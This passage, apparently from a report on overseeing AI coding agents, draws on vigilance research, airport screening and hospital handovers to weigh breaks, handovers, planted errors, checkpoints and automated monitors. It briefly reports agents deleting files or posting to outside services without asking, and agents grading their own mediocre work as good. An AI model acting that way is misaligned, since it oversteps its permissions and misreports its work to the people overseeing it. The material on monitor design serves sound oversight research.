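Mackworth's observers recovered after half an hour off, but much shorter breaks can work too. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched a clock-like dial for double steps and also pressed buttons when lights flashed. Without interruptions, they caught fewer double steps and responded to the lights more slowly as the session went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. Martin, Whittaker and Johnston (2022), in *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement*, found that one-minute breaks between blocks were enough to restore performance on a task that required quick responses to a simple signal.

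Whether a break is the right remedy depends on the cause of the decline, which is still disputed. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* (2023) points out that the natural remedy is rest if monitoring overloads people, but a more stimulating task if it bores them.

On either account, waiting is a poor substitute for a break. Schumann, Steinborn and colleagues (2022), in *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World*, do not count time as rest if a person has to stay alert and cannot put the goal aside. An engineer who spends ten minutes waiting for the agent's next request has therefore not had a break.

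The benefits of breaks are less consistent in more demanding work. *Give me a break!* (2022), a meta-analysis of breaks shorter than ten minutes, found that they left people more vigorous and less tired. The breaks improved performance on clerical and creative tasks but not on cognitively demanding ones, and longer breaks helped performance more. Judging an agent's commands is probably cognitively demanding, so an engineer might feel less tired after a short break but catch no more errors.

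Longer breaks also have drawbacks. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement* (2022), a 15-minute rest in the middle of a task made people respond faster immediately afterwards, but the improvement had disappeared by the end of the session. The same researchers had earlier found no benefit from five minutes. They also cite evidence that performance falls more steeply after a long break than after a short one. Schumann and colleagues describe a "restart cost", in which people partly lose their mental hold on a task if they are away too long. The effect could be large for an engineer who has to remember what an agent has already tried.

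What people do during a break seems to matter less than whether they take one. Schumann and colleagues cite a field experiment that found this. In *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration*, Jagacinski (2026) argues that natural scenes can restore attention, but reports five vigilance experiments in which images of nature restored it no better than the control conditions did. Some declines seem to happen whatever kind of break people take. In *Sustaining student concentration* (2025), students' vigilance fell during a seminar in every break condition.

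### A bias that rest did not remove

The clearest example of rest failing to help comes from a task that resembles approving requests. In *Face matching in a long task*, Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015) tested two measures that Britain's Border Force had suggested for passport officers. Students saw 1,000 pairs of photographs and decided whether each pair showed the same person. Half the pairs were mismatches, equivalent to a traveller using somebody else's passport, and answering "match" was equivalent to letting the traveller through.

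One group of 25 students took a five-minute break after every 200 pairs, with magazines to read. Another 25 moved to a different room at the same points. The table shows how often they recognised a mismatch, combining the 40 pairs before each interruption with the 40 pairs after it.

| Mismatches recognised | First interruption | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute break | 72.9% | 65.1% | 63.1% | 60.2% |
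| Change of room | 71.7% | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.3% |

Accuracy on true matches stayed between 84% and 88% in the group that took breaks. The students did not do significantly better just after a break than just before it, and their performance declined much as it did in a control group that worked without breaks. Too little rest is unlikely to explain the lack of improvement, because by the end the students were finishing 200 pairs in under ten minutes, which gave them about one minute of rest for every two minutes of work. The room changes, if anything, made students slightly more inclined to answer "match".

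The students became more biased towards answering "match" during the task, and their sensitivity (*d*′) fell from 1.89 around the first break to 1.58 around the fourth. By the formulas given earlier, the change in bias accounts for roughly 60% of the extra mismatches they missed. Their time per correct answer also fell, from about 3.5 seconds to 2.2.

These changes suggest why rest helped Mackworth's observers but not these students. A break can restore the attention of someone whose mind has wandered, but someone who has settled into a quick routine, with "match" as the default answer, can resume it as soon as the break ends. Alenezi and colleagues also doubt that mental fatigue explains the decline. It is less clear how the routine developed. The students can't have learned that mismatches were rare, because half the pairs were mismatches. Growing familiarity with the faces doesn't fully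 explain it either, since the decline began after the first 40 pairs and no pair appeared twice in the first 200.

However, the distinction between lapses and habits may be too sharp. Klein and Feltmate quote Donald Broadbent's 1961 suspicion that watchers recover after a rest because their criterion shifts back. If he was right, rest can change how readily people object, and five minutes of rest may have been too short. With only 25 students in each group, Alenezi and colleagues could also have missed a modest benefit.

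"Approve" could become the default in the same way for someone supervising an agent. An engineer who has drifted into approving everything might return from a coffee break refreshed and still approve everything. This is an inference from results with photographs of faces, but a team could easily test it by planting errors just before and just after breaks.

### Twenty minutes at the X-ray machine

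Airport security has one of the few legal limits on continuous watching. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, and must then spend at least 10 minutes away from image review. The limit applies only when the flow of images is uninterrupted. Screeners may do other work during those 10 minutes, so the rule allows rotation as well as rest.

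The limit is believed to come from laboratory studies of vigilance rather than research on baggage, according to an airport security expert cited in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023). Tests with X-ray images have given it mixed support.

In *Why stop after 20 minutes?* (2020), a simulation by some of the same researchers, professional screeners worked for an hour, either without stopping or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening. Performance did not decline in either group. The breaks reduced distress but did not affect performance. Buser and colleagues also describe an experiment in which novices screened for an hour with ten-minute breaks, five-minute breaks or breaks whenever they chose. Detection did not differ between the three schedules.

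Whether detection declines seems to depend on pace. Meuter and Lacherez (2016), as summarised by Buser and colleagues, analysed data from a working airport where screeners worked for up to 30 minutes. Detection held steady at a low pace. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, they caught 94% of test threats at first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. Their miss rate more than doubled in half an hour, and most of the increase came after 20 minutes, when the European rule would have stopped them.

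Buser and colleagues then ran a field trial at an international airport. For 18 weeks, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. All worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The two groups caught almost the same share of test threats, 85.5% and 85.7%. With so few screeners, the trial could have missed a real difference of about four percentage points in either direction.

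In the group that worked longer, detection fell over time only when the workload was high. In the researchers' model, a typical screener under that workload caught roughly 87% of test threats earlier in a session and 81% later. At every workload, screeners became slightly faster and sent slightly fewer bags for a hand search. Buser and colleagues interpret this as people saving effort, which does little harm until the bags come too quickly. They suggest repeating the trial elsewhere before airports consider a session limit of 30 or 40 minutes.

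The trial may make long sessions look better than they are, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired. Sessions presumably reached 50 minutes only when people still felt fit to continue. Sessions in the longer group averaged 35 minutes, not 60. Fifteen of these screeners answered a survey, and on average they considered about 32 minutes ideal and found it hard to continue after 39. Letting people stop when they need to might be a good policy, though it relies on them noticing when they are tired.

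In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) are much more pessimistic about long watches. They argue that attention may have a biological limit that training and motivation cannot raise, and cite a review that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear and other work. In many of the reviewed studies, the effect size (partial eta squared) was above 0.70, which they take to mean that time on task alone accounts for most of the variation in performance. But partial eta squared leaves out stable differences between people. At the airport, those differences explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, workload, time of day and session date combined. Choosing good screeners may therefore improve detection more than shortening their sessions.

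### Minutes, requests and staff

Air traffic controllers work under looser limits than baggage screeners. British rules have long allowed controllers two hours of continuous duty before a break of at least 30 minutes, which is six times as long as a European baggage screener may watch. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* (2022) describes research on how long people can work without a break as often contradictory, possibly because the jobs studied were so different. Controllers talk to pilots and make plans, while screeners mostly look for items that are rarely present.

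An engineer's job has elements of both, so neither number transfers directly. Meuter and Lacherez found a decline when screeners saw more than 5.4 images a minute, which is 108 images in 20 minutes. An engineer who handles 400 requests in eight hours takes more than two hours to see that many. This engineer should stop after 20 minutes if time on task causes the decline, but could continue for about six times as long if the number of decisions causes it. The airport results support a limit that depends on pace. A team could let people watch a slow agent for an hour and relieve them much sooner when five agents are sending requests at once. The exact limits would be guesses until someone measured detection at different paces.

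Shift limits also require more staff. If monitors work twenty minutes on and ten off, keeping two posts filled all day takes three people, one more than without breaks, unless the ten minutes go to other useful work. With two hours on and half an hour off, four posts take five people. Most engineers who supervise an agent have nobody to relieve them, so their breaks are safe only if the agent pauses until they return.

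An agent that asks for approval will wait while its monitor is on break, but one that runs by itself may keep working, and then frequent breaks can do more harm than good. Suppose a tired engineer who never leaves misses 30% of errors, while one who follows the airport schedule stays fresh and misses 10% of the errors that occur on watch. If the agent works through the breaks, a third of its errors occur when nobody is watching. The rested engineer misses all of those and 10% of the rest, or 40% altogether. The breaks help only if the agent pauses, a colleague takes over, or the engineer later reviews what the agent did during them.

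Rotation can avoid some of this loss, because the person moves to other useful work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, but did not test, moving people between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI, partly to maintain their skills. The students' change of rooms is not a fair test of rotation either, because they kept doing the same task. If boredom causes the decline, writing code for half an hour should help an engineer, but moving from one agent's approval queue to another's probably would not.

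### What a rested replacement doesn't know

For long runs, a company might split monitoring into shifts, as hospitals do with patient care. But hospital trials show that replacing tired people with rested ones does not always reduce errors.

The ROSTERS trial (Landrigan et al., 2020) compared two schedules for junior doctors in six American children's intensive care units, one that included shifts of 24 hours or more and one that capped shifts at 16 hours. The doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule with shorter shifts, compared with 79 on the other. They also had more patients each on the shorter shifts, an average of 8.8 instead of 6.7, and the difference in errors disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. The trial is therefore better evidence about workload than about handovers. A company that shortened its monitors' shifts without hiring more people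 could likewise end up giving each monitor more agents to watch.

The larger iCOMPARE trial covered 63 American training programmes in internal medicine, some of which kept the standard limits on shift length while others could exceed them. Patients' death rates were not meaningfully worse in the programmes with flexible limits. Either long shifts did less harm than expected, or the continuity they provided made up for the fatigue. Death rates also don't reflect many of the mistakes junior doctors make, because senior staff catch them.

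Better handovers seem to help. In 2014, Starmer and colleagues reported that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30% after nine children's hospitals introduced I-PASS, a structured handover. The departing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what remains to be done and explains what to do if specific problems arise. The incoming doctor then repeats the main points back. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements could have contributed. However, the rate of non-preventable harm hardly changed, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation.

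The same trade between rest and knowledge applies to agents. Suppose a tired engineer misses 30% of all errors. A fresh replacement misses only 10% of ordinary ones but 80% of those that make sense only to someone who knows the session's history, such as a command that repeats a fix the agent tried and abandoned that morning. If a share *s* of the errors depends on history, the replacement misses

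0.1 × (1 − *s*) + 0.8 × *s*

of them. This is less than 30% only while *s* is below about 29%. A good handover changes the result considerably. If it halves the replacement's miss rate on history-dependent errors to 40%, the switch is worthwhile until those errors make up two thirds of the total.

The equivalent of I-PASS for an agent might cover which live systems it can reach, what it has done, what it will do next, and which events should make the monitor stop it. The incoming engineer should also read the original instructions, because the agent's own summary may have dropped a rule, and an engineer who read only that summary would not know the rule was missing.

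Overlapping shifts would give the newcomer time to learn, but having two people watch the same agent does not necessarily make monitoring twice as safe. Sharpe and colleagues warn that when several people work alongside an AI system, each may assume that a colleague or the system will catch a failure. They found very little research on how such teams share responsibility. A company with overlapping shifts should at least make clear who, at any moment, has both the authority and the duty to stop the agent if necessary.

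### Planting errors on purpose

In addition to schedules, airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. According to Hofer and Schwaninger's *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, the screener receives a message after catching or missing a planted threat, and after raising an alarm when the machine had planted nothing.

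Planting threats makes targets less rare, which should reduce the tendency to miss them. In Buser and colleagues' trial, about 2.2% of the images seen by the group that worked longer contained a planted threat. Planted threats also let the airport calculate a hit rate for each screener, which it could not do from the few real weapons that turn up. The messages give screeners feedback, one of the few things that reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments. If monitors miss errors because they are in the habit of approving, planting errors addresses that habit more directly than a rest does.

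At the same rate of planting, an engineer who handles 400 requests a day would see about nine planted errors a day, or about 180 over 20 working days. If the engineer caught 70% of them, the team would know the true catch rate to within about seven percentage points. But only about 22 of the 180 would come from the first hour of the day, so the team would know the rate for that hour only to within about 19 points. Detecting a decline during the day would therefore take months of data or results pooled across many engineers.

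Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed planted error to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. But one miss is weak evidence of fatigue. If a fresh engineer misses 20% of planted errors and a tired one misses 40%, the tired one is only twice as likely to miss any given error. A fresh engineer who sees nine planted errors a day would be sent on a needless break nearly twice a day. Planted errors are more useful for choosing a whole team's schedule than for deciding when one person should stop.

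Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching for reviews that get quicker while the approval rate stays the same. Screeners in the field trial got quicker too, but at ordinary workloads they did not catch significantly fewer threats, so judging them by speed alone would have raised false alarms about their attention. Tracking review speed is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and people may change how they work to score well on the measure once it affects their performance reviews.

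Planting errors in an agent's work raises problems that airports have had to solve. Staff screen a bag again after the machine projects a fake threat onto it, in case the image hid a real threat. An agent's harness would likewise have to block a planted command even if the engineer approved it, and keep it out of the agent's context so the agent doesn't build on it. The planted errors would also have to resemble the agent's real mistakes. If they all look like crude attempts to delete a disk, engineers will learn to spot the test and may still miss a subtle change to the production database.

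### What the law requires

The European Union sets a time limit for baggage screeners but has not yet set one for people who oversee AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output, and intervene or override it. These requirements don't limit how long one person may watch. Article 14 does require two people to separately confirm a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits.

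An older workplace law, a 1990 EU directive, comes slightly closer. It requires employers to interrupt daily work at display screens with periodic breaks or changes of activity. The directive would cover many engineers who supervise agents, but it sets no number of minutes and is meant to protect workers' health rather than the quality of their oversight.

Sharpe and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that ergonomics has no agreed standards based on vigilance research for how long people can monitor continuously. They name supervisors of semi-autonomous vehicles as an especially visible group to study, because the car rarely fails but the person must be ready when it does. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that rules for AI describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. A regulator could require companies to plant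 errors, measure how many their monitors miss, and justify their schedules with the results. That would be easier to defend than copying the 20-minute rule, because even at a single airport the effect of time depended so much on workload and on the individual.

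## Checkpoints, fresh starts and automated monitors

Breaks and shifts can refresh only the human monitor. To refresh the agent too, a team can divide a long task into parts, check the result of each part, and give the agent a fresh context for the next. Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic have described working roughly this way, but the companies have published few measurements of how much it helps, and Anthropic has dropped some of the steps for newer models. How often to check depends on how long a check takes and how often the agent makes errors. With plausible numbers, the best interval is a little under an hour, but scheduled checks don't protect against an irreversible action between them.

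### How to divide a long task

An agent with a fresh context has no information about the earlier work except what it can read, so anything it needs must be in a file. Osmani, in *Long-running Agents*, quotes Anthropic's comparison with a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026), a conference series, describes the files that Anthropic's harness used in November 2025. A first agent turned a short request, such as building a copy of the messaging program Slack, into a list of features, a progress file, a code repository and a start-up script. Each feature had a flag showing whether it passed its tests, and later agents built the features one at a time.

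The engineer who is moving a codebase to a new database could divide the work by table. First the agent writes the tests that every converted table must pass, and the engineer forbids it to edit or delete them. The work on each table then follows the same five steps:

1. The agent converts the table and saves the result in the code repository, so that anyone can return to this version later.
2. It runs the tests. If they fail, it repairs the work or goes back to the last version that passed.
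3. It writes a handover note listing what it finished, what it tried without success, and what comes next.
4. The harness copies the engineer's rules, including the one about the production database, word for word into the instructions for the next session.
5. A new session starts with an empty context. The agent reads the rules, the note and the repository's history, and runs a basic test before changing anything.

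Most of this follows Anthropic's guide to prompting its models. The fourth step is there because a handover note, like a compaction summary, can leave a rule out.

Repeating every instruction is less useful than it once was. According to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), earlier Claude models sometimes needed repetition. For newer models, such as Claude Opus 5, the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt with no measurable loss on its coding tests. Some of the old instructions conflicted. For example, a single request might include instructions both to document code as appropriate and to add no comments. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that tried putting everything into one large instruction file. The file crowded out the task and soon went out of date, and the team replaced it with about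 100 lines that point to other documents.

Neither account shows that a team can safely leave out its most important rules, since coding tests don't measure whether an agent obeys them. Putting a short list of prohibited actions in every context seems a reasonable compromise.

A fresh context also doesn't undo mistakes in the files. Lopopolo's team found that agents copied the code's existing patterns, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, but they later gave much of this job to agents that search the code for deviations on a regular schedule. A false statement in a handover note could spread in the same way, so there is good reason to run the tests before writing the note.

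### What fresh starts have achieved

In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic explained that the company had started clearing the context completely between parts of a task because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Anthropic's engineers call this "context anxiety". Compaction alone did not stop it, but starting a new session with a handover note did. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not behave this way, so Rajasekaran ran it in one continuous session, with the harness compacting the history. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the context resets as "dead weight" on that model.

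Other advice from Anthropic, however, favors resets. Its guide to Claude Code warns that performance degrades as the context fills, and its prompting guide suggests considering a fresh context instead of compaction, because recent models are very good at working out the state of a project from its files. Both positions could be right, since a model that no longer stops early might still make more mistakes late in a session. Anthropic would have to publish error rates for the same work with and without resets to settle the question.

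Anthropic has published some figures for a milder measure, deleting old tool results from the context. In September 2025, its *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that this improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29%. Adding a file in which the model could store notes raised the gain to 39%. The size of these gains is hard to judge without the starting score, since a relative gain of 29% would take an agent from 50% to about 65%, or from 20% to 26%. In a separate test of 100 turns, deleting old results cut token use by 84% and let agents finish work that they would otherwise have abandoned when the context was full. Some of the benefit therefore came from having more room, not from making fewer errors per step.

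Zeng and colleagues provide independent support, finding that several ways of trimming or storing context substantially improved the success rates of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 in environments of 128,000 tokens. Frontier models generally gained more than open ones, so a harness that helps one agent may do little for another. In Mittal's tests, shortening the history even did harm.

One safeguard is to keep what compaction removes. Anthropic's hosted service for agents stores a complete log of each session outside the context. After a crash, a new harness can resume from the last recorded event, and the agent can reread the events just before a particular step. A person could use such a log to find when an error first appeared.

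### How often to check

Suppose that errors stay hidden until the engineer checks the work, and that finding one means returning to the last checked version and redoing everything since. Let a check take *C* hours, let the agent make *λ* errors an hour, and let *τ* be the number of hours of work between checks. Checking then costs *C*/*τ* hours for every hour of work. Each interval has a chance of about *λτ* of containing an error, and an error wastes the whole interval of *τ* hours, so redone work costs about *λτ* per hour. The total is

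*C*/*τ* + *λτ*.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

*τ* = √(*C*/*λ*).

If a check takes ten minutes and the agent makes one error every four hours (*λ* = 0.25), the best interval is about 49 minutes.

| Time between checks | Checking, per hour of work | Redone work, per hour of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | 44 minutes |
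| 30 minutes | 20 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 27.5 minutes |
| 49 minutes | 12 minutes | 12 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 80 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 20 minutes | 27.5 minutes |
| 2 hours | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 minutes |

With any interval between 30 and 80 minutes, the time lost is at most about three minutes an hour more than with the best interval. This leeway is useful because few teams know their agent's error rate with any precision.

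The formula assumes that an interval seldom contains more than one error and that the agent makes no new errors while redoing the work. A fuller calculation that allows for both gives an interval of 44 minutes instead of 49, and an overhead of 28 minutes per hour instead of 24. If the engineer can tell when the error entered and keep the sound work before it, an error wastes only half an interval on average, and the rough formula gives an interval of 69 minutes.

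It also treats an hour of the engineer's time as worth the same as an hour of the agent's. Lopopolo's team considered human attention its only truly scarce resource and thought corrections took little effort. If an hour of the engineer's time is worth ten of the agent's, the fuller calculation gives almost two hours between checks.

When the error rate rises during a session, checks should become more frequent. In the eight-hour example, *λ* rises from 0.25 to 0.75, which shortens the best interval from 49 minutes to 28. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the decisive fault usually came early, which suggests adding a check near the start. A team with no data on its own agent could reasonably add the early check and also shorten the intervals as the session goes on.

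Checks also miss errors. If each one has a probability *m* of missing a given error, and later checks have an independent chance of finding it, the error survives for an average of 1/(1 − *m*) intervals. The best interval becomes

*τ* = √(*C*(1 − *m*)/*λ*).

With a miss rate of 30%, that is 41 minutes. For reviewers who miss as much as Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, it is 18 minutes, and checking and redoing work would together take more than an hour for every hour of progress. Improving such a check would help far more than repeating it. Frequent checks may also make the reviewer less careful, and an error that looks correct the first time will probably look correct the second time.

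### Resetting the person, the agent or both

A checkpoint can also serve as a reset. In the eight-hour example, the agent's error rate triples over the day, and so does the monitor's miss rate, from 10% to 30%. Suppose that a handover after four hours returns one or both rates to their morning level and has no downsides.

| Reset after four hours | Undetected errors over the day |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.87 |
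| Monitor only | 0.62 |
| Agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.47 |

Without a reset, 0.23 errors get through in the first four hours and 0.63 in the last four. Resetting both at the halfway point lowers the second figure to 0.23. The two single resets work equally well only because both rates triple in the example. Resetting both every two hours would lower the total to 0.32, but no number of resets could lower it below 0.20, the total for a day on which neither rate rises.

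Real handovers can introduce errors. Resetting only the agent prevents 0.25 undetected errors per session, and the monitor misses an average of 25% of errors in the afternoon, so one extra error per session from a poor handover note would cancel the whole gain. Fewer extra errors would cancel it if the note omitted a rule and the monitor relied on the same note, because the monitor would miss more of them. If the monitor missed 90% of these errors, the reset would do more harm than good if it caused one in more than about 28% of sessions.

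The result also depends on how quickly the monitor's performance declines again after a rest. If its miss rate followed the laboratory curve, rising from 10% to 30% in the first half hour after every rest and then staying there, a single rest at midday would reduce undetected errors only from 1.19 to 1.16. Resetting the agent instead would reduce them to 0.89. If the agent's error rate stayed constant, a fresh context would have the drawbacks of a handover and no benefit.

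### What should set off a check

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in its research organisation involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, so the agents may have run for much less time. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these tasks would have failed without help, or when the help came. Still, an engineer who leaves an agent working on a task of this size overnight can't count on finding it finished in the morning.

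Checks at fixed times can catch errors that nobody suspects, but they can come at a bad moment. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a second model reviewed a coding agent's work every five steps. At step 10 the agent had just opened the code containing the bug, but the reviewer concluded that the agent had not found the bug and told it to keep exploring. The reviewer suggested a repair after step 15, but by then the agent had decided to submit its work without one.

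Irreversible actions are the clearest case for stopping. Anthropic estimates that they make up 0.8% of tool calls, or about three of the engineer's 400 daily requests. In its prompting guide, the company warns that Claude Opus 4.6 may delete files or post to outside services without asking unless the user tells it to ask first. A block in the harness would be safer than an instruction because it doesn't depend on what remains in the context. However, stopping only before irreversible actions doesn't catch reversible errors. An agent could convert dates wrongly in forty tables, each easy to restore, and not ask for approval until it is ready to switch customers to the new database.

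Automatic tests can catch many of those errors and take little time to run. By the formula above, an agent should run a one-minute set of tests about every 15 minutes. If the tests catch half of all errors, the best interval between the engineer's ten-minute reviews grows from 49 to 69 minutes. When a test fails, the agent can usually try to fix the problem itself. In Lopopolo's project, agents reproduced bugs, tested their own repairs and asked a person only when a decision required judgement. But tests find only the faults that somebody thought to test for, which is why they missed the hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

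An agent can also stop to ask. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it as tasks became more complex. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reasons were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
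| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

About a third of the stops were for information or access that the agent lacked, so they were not really checks on its work. The other stops have an advantage over an ordinary permission prompt because a specific question directs the engineer's attention to the decision that matters. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. More seriously, an agent that is confident in a wrong decision has no reason to ask about it. Questions also go unanswered overnight, and Lopopolo reports single runs of more than six hours, often while the engineers were asleep.

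A commentary on Lopopolo's article, *Harness Engineering*, argues that a good harness should direct human input to where it matters most. The engineer in the example might check three irreversible actions and do seven scheduled reviews in a day, with tests running in between. At ten minutes each, these ten checks would take 100 minutes. Clicking through 400 prompts at ten seconds each would take 67 minutes, so the engineer would spend only about half an hour more and have time to think about every decision. Nobody has tested whether this would catch more errors, but it seems very likely, given how few Anthropic's testers caught.

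### Programs that detect drift

A program can also watch for signs that an agent is in trouble. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues built one called LivePlan, which they described in August 2026. It uses fixed rules to detect ten patterns in a coding agent's run. If the pattern is serious, such as submitting a repair without testing it or repeating the same action, LivePlan blocks the agent's next action. If it may be harmless, such as a long search through the code, LivePlan lets the agent continue but adds advice. The advice comes from a stored message or from a second, stronger model, which LivePlan consults only after a rule has detected a problem.

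The researchers tested three agents on 264 difficult repairs to Python software. The table shows the share that each agent completed.

| Agent's model | No monitor | Rules with stored messages | Stronger model every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

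For the two weaker agents, most of the gain came from getting a stronger model's advice, regardless of when it arrived. Giving the advice when the rules detected a problem, instead of every five steps, added two to five percentage points. For Gemini that was six tasks, which could easily be chance, although all three agents did better with this timing. LivePlan cost somewhat more than fixed five-step checks for two agents and less for the third. When a model instead waited until the end of the run to review it and write a new plan for a second attempt, two of the three agents did worse than with no monitor.

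The strongest agent gained the least from LivePlan, and current agents are stronger still. They presumably loop and skip tests less often, so a program that looks for these faults would find fewer of them.

LivePlan's rules cover how the agent works, not whether its work is right, so an agent that plans, edits and tests the wrong database would satisfy all of them. But users can add their own rules, such as one that blocks any command naming the production database. The program stores this rule outside the agent's context, so compaction can't remove it, and it applies as strictly at step 400 as at step 4. However, it would not block a command that refers to the database by another name.

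### Automated monitors that use judgement

Many errors break no fixed rule, so developers who want to catch them without a person use a second model as the monitor. Rajasekaran found that agents asked to grade their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when it was plainly mediocre. Rajasekaran's harness therefore used a separate evaluator, which opened the finished application and clicked through it as a user would. Before each part of the work, the evaluator and the agent building the application agreed in writing on what "done" would mean. The agreement for one part, the level editor in an application for making video games, had 27 criteria.

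Written criteria may help people too. In the first experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, users' ideas of a correct result often changed while the agent worked, and a reviewer whose standard shifts during a session can't easily tell whether the agent has met it.

The evaluator was a poor monitor at first. It would find a real problem, decide that it wasn't important, and approve the work anyway. Rajasekaran had to compare its logs with his own judgement and rewrite its instructions several times, and even then it missed bugs in less obvious parts of the application. Still, the version with a planner and an evaluator produced a playable game, while a single agent produced a game maker in which the characters did not respond to the controls. The version with the planner and evaluator cost more than 20 times as much. Several things changed at once in this single comparison, so it can't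 show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into parts and moved the evaluation to the end. The agent built a music program in a run of about four hours, including more than two hours of continuous building. The evaluator still found missing features, such as a recording button that did not record. Rajasekaran concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only for work near the limit of what the agent can do reliably alone.

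Liu, Dehghan and colleagues worry about the opposite bias, arguing that a model asked both to diagnose a run and to advise the agent will tend to find a problem even where there is none, and may push a sound run off course. Both concerns can be valid because a model asked for advice has to suggest something, while one asked for a grade can simply approve. A team can measure both tendencies by giving its monitor some work with planted errors and some without.

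An automated monitor that catches only half of all errors could help about as much as a perfect reset. If it kept that rate throughout the eight-hour day and caught errors independently of the human monitor, undetected errors would fall from 0.87 to 0.43, compared with 0.47 from resetting both the agent and the person at midday. The gain would be smaller if the two monitors tended to miss the same errors, which is likely when both rely on the agent's own account of its work. Models also differ in how well they handle long histories, as Zeng and colleagues' results show for agents, so a team needs to measure how well its chosen monitor performs on histories as long as those it will read.
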